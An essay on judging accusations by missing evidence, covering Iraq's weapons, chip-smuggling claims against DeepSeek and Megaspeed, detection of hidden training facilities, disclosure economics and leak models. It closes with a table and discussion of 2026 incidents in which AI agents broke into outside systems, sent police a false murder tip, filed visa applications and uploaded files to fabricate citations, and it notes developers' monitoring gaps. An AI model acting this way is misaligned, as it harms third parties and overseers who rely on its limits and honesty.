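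Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held a large collection of documents.

Kamel told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed the weapons, and this turned out to be largely correct. For years afterwards, American officials cited his defection as proof that inspectors couldn't trust Iraq, but said much less about that claim.

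### The weapons Iraq no longer had

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on Iraq's past behaviour and its failure to account for old stocks. They also had reports of mobile biological laboratories from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. US intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves. Iraq had also tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets.

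In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq of having active programmes. He thinks better analysis would have made the intelligence agencies less certain but probably wouldn't have led them to the truth. Given the evidence in October 2002, a careful observer might have put the probability that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons at 70% or 80%, and the probability that it had revived its nuclear programme much lower.

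Both numbers should have dropped over the winter. UN inspectors returned in November and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, some at sites suggested by foreign intelligence agencies. They found no stockpiles. In early March 2003 the head of the international nuclear agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

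A US-led survey team then searched the country with more access than any inspector had ever had. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, and found no sign that production had resumed. An innocent state would normally try to clear its name, but Saddam had a reason not to try very hard, because he wanted to keep the option of rebuilding his programmes and wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

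### When finding nothing counts as proof

A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Iraq's earlier deceptions had embarrassed analysts, who were determined not to be fooled again. Those deceptions were a good reason to think Iraq more likely to be hiding weapons. But according to the commission, analysts came to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding the weapons well.

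They also misread satellite pictures. Suspected chemical sites looked busier than before partly because satellites were photographing them more often.

Treating an empty site as a sign of clever hiding makes the accusation impossible to refute. If finding weapons would make the accusation more probable, finding none must make it less probable, unless the search had no chance of finding any. This follows from the arithmetic of probability. With C for the claim and F for finding something,

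P(C) = P(F) × P(C | F) + P(not F) × P(C | not F)

The probability that an accusation is true, as judged before a search, is a weighted average of the probabilities it would have after each of the two possible results, so the two results can't both raise it. Someone who says that both would support the accusation has made a mistake, or had decided before the search began.

The mistake is tempting because a search that finds nothing does make it more likely that a country is hiding weapons well. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries in Iraq's position, 50 have weapons and hide them badly, 30 have weapons and hide them well, and 20 have none. Inspectors find weapons in 80% of the countries that hide them badly and 10% of those that hide them well. They find nothing in 57 countries: 10 that hide weapons badly, 27 that hide them well and the 20 that have none.

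Among those 57, the share hiding weapons well has risen from 30% to 47%, so an analyst is right to conclude that "if they have weapons, they must be very good at hiding them." But the analysts missed that the share with any weapons at all had dropped from 80% to 65%.

A search can also turn up indirect evidence. If inspectors find that somebody has just scraped the floor of an empty building and repaved the yard, that may well support the accusation. But a search tests the accusation only if the accuser can name beforehand a result that would make the accusation less likely.

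### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The accusations against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, concern hardware that American law restricts. The company said in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million. Nvidia had made the H800 for the Chinese market and could legally sell it there until October 2023. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s and couldn't talk about them because of export controls. He didn't give a source. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, but thought many were H800s and H20s, another type made for China.

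The two totals don't contradict DeepSeek's account. A company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them, and DeepSeek gave the number used for one training run. It also said that its $5.6 million cost left out earlier research and experiments, though many readers took that figure to be the cost of developing the model from scratch.

Outsiders can partly check the claim about the training run. DeepSeek published the model, which uses about 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), and said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a standard approximation, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of chip time, so each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. That's about a third of the H800's theoretical speed for ordinary training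 arithmetic, so the claim is quite believable. But the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own figure, and the calculation doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used.

US officials have since made stronger accusations. In June 2025 Reuters quoted one as saying that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 Reuters reported another official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, a newer type that Nvidia could not legally sell in China. The official didn't explain how the government got this information, but said the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

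If DeepSeek was going to remove those signs, outsiders could learn almost nothing from their absence, and it couldn't support the accusation. The officials may have excellent secret evidence, but US officials also said they had it about yellow rain and Iraq. No court or published US government ruling has found that DeepSeek smuggled chips. The United States has held off adding the company to its trade blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited by The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A government can have trade or diplomatic reasons to wait, so the delay isn't a sign of innocence.

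Some chip smuggling certainly occurs. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. It is therefore very likely, even before looking at evidence about any particular company, that some Chinese company has smuggled chips, but the claim that DeepSeek trained a particular model on them needs its own evidence.

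### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore, spun off from a Chinese games business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The dollar figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. If each chip and its share of the surrounding machinery cost perhaps $40,000, that would be about 115,000 chips.

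The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Megaspeed had sent restricted chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). That Nvidia gave up such a large customer is some evidence that it was worried, but a request from federal investigators would worry most suppliers whatever the customer had done. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the inquiry.

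The case became famous in October 2026 because of a New York Times story about Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The newspaper reported that American intelligence officials had judged her to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. China calls the spying claims "groundless". NPR said it couldn't verify them independently, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

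On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology and will probably not get one. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) quotes the department's reason as the "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting chips. A company that had never diverted a chip could meet that test, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Prosecutors had not charged the company when it was listed.

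Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation. Another company on the list, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

We can infer little about Megaspeed's guilt from the timing of the listing, because Commerce may have acted out of embarrassment, whether or not it had new evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted the company on the list for months. Commerce acted less than four weeks after the newspaper story, under heavy criticism from Congress. Critics suspect that Nvidia's influence had held Commerce back, but Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

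Newspapers often conflate the claims that Megaspeed served Chinese customers, that it moved chips into China, and that the chips trained a secret model. The rentals to Alibaba support the first claim and may have been legal. Lau and colleagues note that Commerce acted only on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The criminal investigation is about smuggling. None of the public accusations against Megaspeed identifies a secret training run.

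### Would anyone notice an undeclared training run?

A government that secretly trains a powerful model needs a facility to house the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large an undeclared facility would have to be before outsiders were likely to notice it, measuring size by the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power. If nobody tries to hide it, a facility equal to 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 10 megawatts, is mostly detectable, mainly by satellite. Detection is much harder at 1,000 and close to hopeless at 100.

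They think that if a state tries to hide a facility, outsiders can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They don't put percentages on any of this, so any precise chance of detection attributed to them is someone else's figure.

An H100 chip has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, and 100,000 would take 29 days. A project of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out could therefore train a model above the threshold within a year. A much larger run would need either more chips, which are harder to hide, or more time, during which rivals would move ahead.

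The figure of 10,000 is less certain than it looks because it rests on a single study. In that study, a computer program searched satellite images and identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may detect more than the program did, but a determined state may also try harder to hide its data centres than anyone in the sample did. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the dependence on one study and the large uncertainty about deliberate hiding.

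Very large projects are more likely to be detected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a power draw of about 130 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world exceed 10 megawatts. The count could be anywhere from 335 to 1,325, and it probably misses some Chinese sites.

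Another approach is to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and most of those chips probably belong to ordinary owners whom nobody has identified.

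It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has publicly located facilities holding only about 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. The other 85% include chips that well-known companies openly use every day. It is therefore normal that nobody can say where a country's chips are, even if an accuser points to this as a sign of concealment.

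Human sources may reveal secret projects that satellites can't detect. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to look for such projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose combining satellite images, news reports and suppliers' records with inspections of suspicious sites. They warn that inspections become less effective as developers get better at spreading training across many smaller clusters. Inspections also need the suspected state's permission, and no current treaty gives inspectors a right to enter a data centre. For now, outside governments must rely mostly on satellites, intelligence agencies and leaks.

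All these estimates are about finding a hidden building. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A state could carry out an undeclared training run in a known data centre, and outsiders would probably learn of it only from inspectors, monitoring equipment inside the building or an employee who talked.

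## What silence shows

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's records often judge it by what it doesn't say. They reason that a developer with good safety results would publish them, so one that publishes nothing must have bad results. Economists call this the unravelling argument, and it is correct under strict conditions. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked it out for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

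Suppose five developers take the same safety test and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Customers know the five scores, but not which developer got which. Publishing a score costs nothing, and nobody can publish a false one.

1. If all five developers stay silent, customers treat each of them as average, which is 3. The developers with 4 and 5 would look better if they published, so they do.
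2. Customers now know that the silent developers scored 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2. The developer with 3 publishes.
3. The two remaining developers average 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

Disclosure laws would be unnecessary if real companies behaved like this. But each step depends on the one before, so the process can stop early when a condition fails.

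One condition is that disclosure doesn't harm the company. An AI developer that describes an incident may help attackers, or give evidence to people who are suing it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that this kind of harm gives companies with fairly good news a reason to stay silent too. If publishing sets a developer back 1.2 points in the example, the one with a score of 3 ends up with 1.8 by publishing, while customers would rate it 2 if it said nothing. It therefore stays silent, as do the developers that scored 1 and 2.

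### Companies with nothing to tell

A company may also be silent because it has no information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined what happens when investors can't be sure whether a manager has any.

Suppose there are now 100 developers and only 50 have taken the safety test, with ten getting each score from 1 to 5. The other 50 are just as safe on average, but they can't prove that they have no score to publish. Developers that scored 3, 4 or 5 will publish. The 20 that scored 1 or 2 can stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from the 50 untested developers. If all 70 silent developers took the test, they would average about 2.6, so a developer with a score of 2 looks better by saying nothing. Someone who accused a random silent developer of hiding a result would be wrong 71% of the time.

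If 90 of the 100 had taken the test, with 18 getting each score, only those with the lowest score would stay silent. Together with the 10 that hadn't taken the test, that makes 28 silent developers, 64% of whom would be hiding a bad result. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the same idea mathematically. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or has bad news, so managers disclose only some of what they know.

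When a developer is silent, the most useful question is therefore how likely it is to know the fact at issue. If its agent has broken into another organisation and the victim has complained to the developer, it can't plausibly be unaware. Silence tends to become more suspicious over time because the developer has had longer to find out, though Anthropic says it took at least six months to notice its model's January break-in.

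If a company denied false rumours and declined to comment on true ones, reporters would soon learn to treat "no comment" as confirmation. A company that wants to keep any secrets therefore has a reason to decline to comment on false rumours too. If it always does, its refusal to comment has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A refusal is better evidence when the company normally answers that kind of question.

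### People who trust silence too much

Unravelling also requires an audience that is suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

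As with the five developers, receivers should have concluded that a silent sender had a 1. But senders showed their high numbers and withheld their low ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the silent senders. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. Withholding helps a sender when the receiver guesses too high. If senders hide only the 1s and 2s, for example, the best guess after silence is 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 gives the sender an extra point.

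The excess trust appeared when receivers didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who follow AI companies get very little such feedback, since they may wait years to learn what a company knew, if they ever do. So a developer that leaves a bad result out of a report probably gets away with it most of the time.

An accusation can easily lead readers to make the opposite mistake and assume that the company has something to disclose. The receivers knew that every sender had a number, but these readers don't know whether the company has anything to disclose.

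### How a duty to disclose changes the odds

Readers can infer more from silence if companies usually report the incidents they know about. The strength of the inference depends on both the detection rate, which is the share of incidents that the developer itself notices, and the disclosure rate, which is the share of noticed incidents that it reports.

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, each of 1,000 developers has a 20% chance of having had a serious incident this year, and the detection rate is 60%. The disclosure rate is 90% under a strong duty to disclose and 10% under a weak one.

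| Number of developers | Strong duty | Weak duty |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident | 200 | 200 |
| Noticed it | 120 | 120 |
| Reported it | 108 | 12 |
| Said nothing | 892 | 988 |
| Said nothing and had an incident | 92 (10% of the silent) | 188 (19%) |
| Said nothing and knew of an incident | 12 (1.3% of the silent) | 108 (11%) |

With p for the probability of an incident, d for the detection rate and r for the disclosure rate, the two percentages are

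P(incident | silence) = p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

P(known and unreported incident | silence) = pd(1 − r) / (1 − pdr)

Under the strong duty, silence halves the probability of an incident, from 20% to 10%. Under the weak duty, silence lowers it only to 19%, so it is almost no evidence against an incident.

The weak duty makes a company's silence less reassuring, but it also makes the company harder to blame. Under that duty, 108 of the 120 developers that noticed an incident kept quiet, and most of them may have had no obligation to disclose it. The 11% is therefore the chance of non-disclosure, and the chance of concealment could be much lower. Under the strong duty, only 12 of the 120 kept quiet, and a company later proved to be one of them would find its silence hard to justify.

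Better disclosure can't make up for poor detection. Even if every developer reported every incident it noticed, 80 of the 880 silent developers (9%) would have had one. Raising the detection rate to 90%, while leaving the disclosure rate at 90%, lowers that share to 4.5%.

If the detection rate falls to 20%, only 4 of 964 silent developers are hiding an incident they know about, which is 0.4%, down from 1.3%. But 17% of the silent developers have had an incident, and most of those haven't noticed it. A regulator that counted only concealment would mistake the drop in detection for greater honesty.

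The right disclosure rate also depends on who would see a report. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a newspaper reader should use the weak-duty column, while a state official who receives no reports can use something like the strong-duty column, as long as the law covers the event.

### Seven disclosures from 307 incidents

Listed American companies must tell investors about material risks and, under a separate rule, about material cybersecurity incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appear in these companies' filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies. For each matched incident, they then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed in the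 following 12 months.

Seven of the 307 incidents (2.3%) appeared in company filings. Companies identified the event itself in four cases and reported only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, in three. For 278 incidents, they discussed the same general kind of technology or harm without mentioning the event. For the remaining 22, they disclosed nothing related.

The seven mostly involved large costs or legal trouble. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million charge related to restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The others included lawsuits and investigations involving Meta, Tesla and General Motors.

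The other 300 don't show that companies hid incidents, because the incidents came from a database of media reports and were already public. The companies could still have hidden details.

Most of the 300 probably didn't belong in a filing. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and Chincholikar and Chawla put 215 of the 307 incidents in their lowest severity category. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. In 14 cases the company had only hosted somebody else's content or activity, and in eight the database merely mentioned the company. The search also left out earnings calls, press releases and company websites, where some of the incidents may have appeared. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the gap doesn't show that any company withheld information or broke the law.

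Their search could have missed a few disclosures. They read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents and found no disclosures they had missed, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, about 20 more of the 300 incidents would have been disclosed, and the total would still be under a tenth.

The study can't show how often companies hide incidents, because a successfully hidden incident wouldn't be in the database. It also left out 243 incidents matched to private companies, including OpenAI. It is more useful for showing how little a reader can learn when a filing doesn't mention an incident. If companies mention 2.3% of publicly known incidents, and mention secret ones no more often, then a reader who suspects with 20% confidence that a rumoured incident happened should lower that to 19.6% after not finding it in a filing.

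In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation than concealment for most of the gap. They compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings from before and after each one to see whether the company had warned investors about that type of harm. For half of the incidents, it never had. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information.

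Disclosure rules for company filings exist to protect investors, so harm to other people tends to appear in them only if it might cost the company money. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, already covered. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet's filings included no matching risk before or afterwards.

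This is a preprint, and language models did most of the classification, though they agreed closely with a human on a sample. Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, so they aren't fully independent.

Filings can be uninformative even when they mention a danger. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. When nearly every company gives the same warning, it reveals little about any of them. Similarly, companies' cybersecurity warnings had some connection with later breaches, but it weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn investors regardless of their actual exposure.

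*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI-specific risks to existing filings. That could produce more useful information if companies had to describe particular events, but another general list of dangers would add little.

### Would somebody have talked?

People who doubt a cover-up often say that somebody would have talked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this intuition into a formula for the probability that a secret gets out from the inside:

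L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years they have to keep it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year. The formula excludes discovery by outsiders.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. His estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI case.

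Suppose 1,000 people at an AI company know a secret for two years. At the lowest leak rate, the part in brackets is 0.0041 and the chance of exposure is 0.8%. At the highest, they are 0.217 and 35%. The result therefore depends heavily on which of three old scandals the leak rate comes from.

(The formula also has an odd feature. The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year never passes 63%, even if a million people know. For 1,000 people over two years this hardly matters. Treating every person-year as a separate chance to leak gives 39% at the highest rate, compared with 35%.)

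The leak rates are uncertain too. Grimes didn't know how many people knew each secret, so he deliberately used large numbers, which lower the estimated rate. For PRISM, he counted all the agency's roughly 30,000 staff. If only 1,000 of them had known, the leak rate would be 30 times as high, and the chance of exposure in the AI example would rise from 0.8% to 21%.

Another error could instead make the rates too high, because the sample contains only secrets that came out. Grimes acknowledges this, but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate, and points out that even relatively small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. The Watergate example doesn't help much, because it is also a secret that came out.

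If a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, then learns that none of the 1,000 people who would have known about it has talked in two years, the probability falls to 6.7% at the highest leak rate and 9.9% at the lowest. If only 30 people would have known, the chance of a leak in two years is about 1.5% even at the highest rate, so their silence is almost no evidence against the claim. A dangerous test result could easily be known to that few people.

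People inside an organisation can also object for years before the public hears about it, so an outsider who has heard nothing can't conclude that nobody objected. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the forensic scandal, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, before the scandal became public in 1998. Other people raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, before Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972.

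### How many people have to be in on it

Philosophers disagree about how far the number of people involved counts against a claim of conspiracy. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, accepts that real conspiracies happen and that no single feature identifies all false accusations. He objects that when years pass and the evidence doesn't appear, believers must suppose that more and more people are keeping quiet or lying. Eventually they must distrust so many people and institutions that they have little basis for believing anything, including the conspiracy theory.

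Suppose someone claims that a developer hid an incident, and an independent evaluator examines the logs and finds nothing. The accuser can reply that the evaluator is part of the cover-up. If a regulator then agrees with the evaluator, the accuser has to say that the regulator is part of it too. Each addition makes the story less probable, because it requires another group of people to be dishonest and hide it.

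Particularists, such as the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, think people should judge each alleged conspiracy on its own evidence rather than start with a general presumption against conspiracy theories. They can reply to Keeley that many secrets need few people, and that workers can help keep a secret without knowing what it is. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public didn't find out until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Soviet spies knew much earlier, so a secret can leak to one group without reaching others.

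Each side seems right about a different kind of accusation. The claim that a developer hid one test result from a regulator might require only a few dozen people to stay quiet, so Keeley's argument barely applies to it. But if somebody claims that every large developer, their outside evaluators and two governments are jointly hiding a superintelligent machine, thousands of people with competing interests would have to cooperate. The particularist can consistently reject that claim too, because the number of people it requires is part of the evidence against it. It is a warning sign when an accusation starts small and grows to include more people because nobody found evidence for it.

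### Gag clauses and whistleblower laws

Former staff may stay quiet because they have promised to. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden from mentioning that the agreement existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story and released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual. Later that year Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

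The agreements made the silence of OpenAI's former staff much weaker evidence that they had few complaints than it seemed. Before Piper's story, outsiders couldn't correct for this because they didn't know about the agreements. Nobody has measured how much such terms reduce leaks. If they cut Grimes's highest leak rate to a tenth, the chance that a secret shared by 1,000 people gets out in two years would fall from 35% to about 5%.

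Staff still can't speak freely after a company ends its non-disparagement agreements, which mainly stop people from criticising it. AI companies still use confidentiality agreements, which stop staff from revealing facts. Employees who own shares also lose money if what they reveal hurts the company.

Whistleblower laws override some of these restrictions. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

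These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an engineer who reported a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but much of what worries people about AI is legal.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. Journalists and outside safety groups aren't on the list, so these protections might not have covered the chats of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, even if the subject was a serious danger.

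The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. The rules protect disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Federal protection in the United States is strongest for people who report securities violations. Companies cannot legally stop anyone from reporting one to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case. There is no similar reward for reporting a dangerous model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public.

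These laws mostly encourage employees to talk to officials. If the laws work, regulators will hear more, but the public may hear less, because someone who has a safe way to reach the attorney general has less reason to risk calling a reporter. A lack of leaks from a developer in 2026 could therefore mean either that its staff have nothing to report or that they have taken their concerns to the state.

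## How AI developers have disclosed incidents so far

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents in 2026 came from developers' own announcements, not from leaks. The table lists the best-documented cases and one older case. Dates are from 2026 unless the table gives another year, and a blank means no clear public date.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Those affected told | Government told | Public learned | Brought to light by |
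|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff, April 2023 | | July 2024 | Press |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | Noticed it themselves | | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Victim |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic models during tests | From April | 21–30 July | By 30 July, at least two of the three | | 30 July | Developer |
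| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | | | 9 September | Developer |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 targets real people in a British government test | | | | Ran the test | 4 August | Government |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Before 4 September | | | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents intrude on RubyGems, a software library | | | | | By 16 September | Third parties |
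| Six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI models | From October 2025 | 25 May (three), 9 July, 9 August | | | 16 September | Developer |
| Meta system gets into places it shouldn't | | | | | By mid-September | Developer |
| OpenAI agents reach non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | | 10 September | 10 September | By 16 November | |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | | | | 25 September | Developer |
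| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes | | | By 27 September | Developer |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | Developer |
| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Developer |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tries to upload a file in another company's test | | | | | October | Rival |
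| OpenAI agents and the Wikimedia Foundation | | | | | By 16 November | |

In the 2023 case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach about fifteen months later. OpenAI's reasons were that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and that it believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. If so, few outsiders had a clear right to know, and "non-disclosure" is a fairer word than "concealment". But OpenAI made that judgement alone, and nobody outside the company could question it until someone talked to a reporter.

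All the other cases involve something an AI model did. The column for governments has few dates, each listed because the incident affected a government body. Developers may have reported the other cases to California, which keeps the reports it receives confidential. Anthropic also told the White House about the false murder tip, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

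### Who noticed first

It is fairly clear who noticed first in 15 of these cases, counting Anthropic's three July break-ins as three and OpenAI's six cases of misbehaviour as six. The developer noticed first in 14 of them. The exception is Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. (The 15 exclude the 2023 hack and the two tests that somebody other than the developer ran.)

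The table leaves out most of the incidents that developers miss, so we can't conclude from it that developers notice 93% of incidents. When a model misbehaves on a developer's own computers, usually only the developer can notice, and the case gets into the table only if the developer then announces it.

Victims don't seem to reliably notice incidents that a developer hasn't disclosed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't detected the break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* says that police confirmed the false tip was in a spam folder only after Anthropic had told them about it. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, was better placed than most to catch an intruder. These cases weaken the argument, often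 made in a developer's defence, that a victim would have complained if there had been a break-in.

Developers themselves often took months to notice incidents. Anthropic took roughly three months to notice the earliest of its July cases. On 25 May, OpenAI discovered that a model had been uploading files to public websites to cite them as sources, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the first such upload to October, about seven months earlier. Among the seven cases where the delay can be roughly estimated, the median is 72 days, which was the delay in the false tip case.

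Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fairly specific explanation for the July cases. That spring, the company had tightened its security and expanded its monitoring of the agents its own staff used, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The three July break-ins happened during tests at a firm called Irregular, where a misunderstanding had left the internet connection open.

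OpenAI's explanation reflects poorly on its planning. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hadn't had sufficient security controls and that models had improved faster than it expected. The unexpected speed would be a better excuse if nobody at OpenAI had foreseen the problem, but according to NPR, the company has admitted that it wasn't monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Attorney General Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). As a plaintiff, the office has an interest in making that claim, but the company's admission partly supports it.

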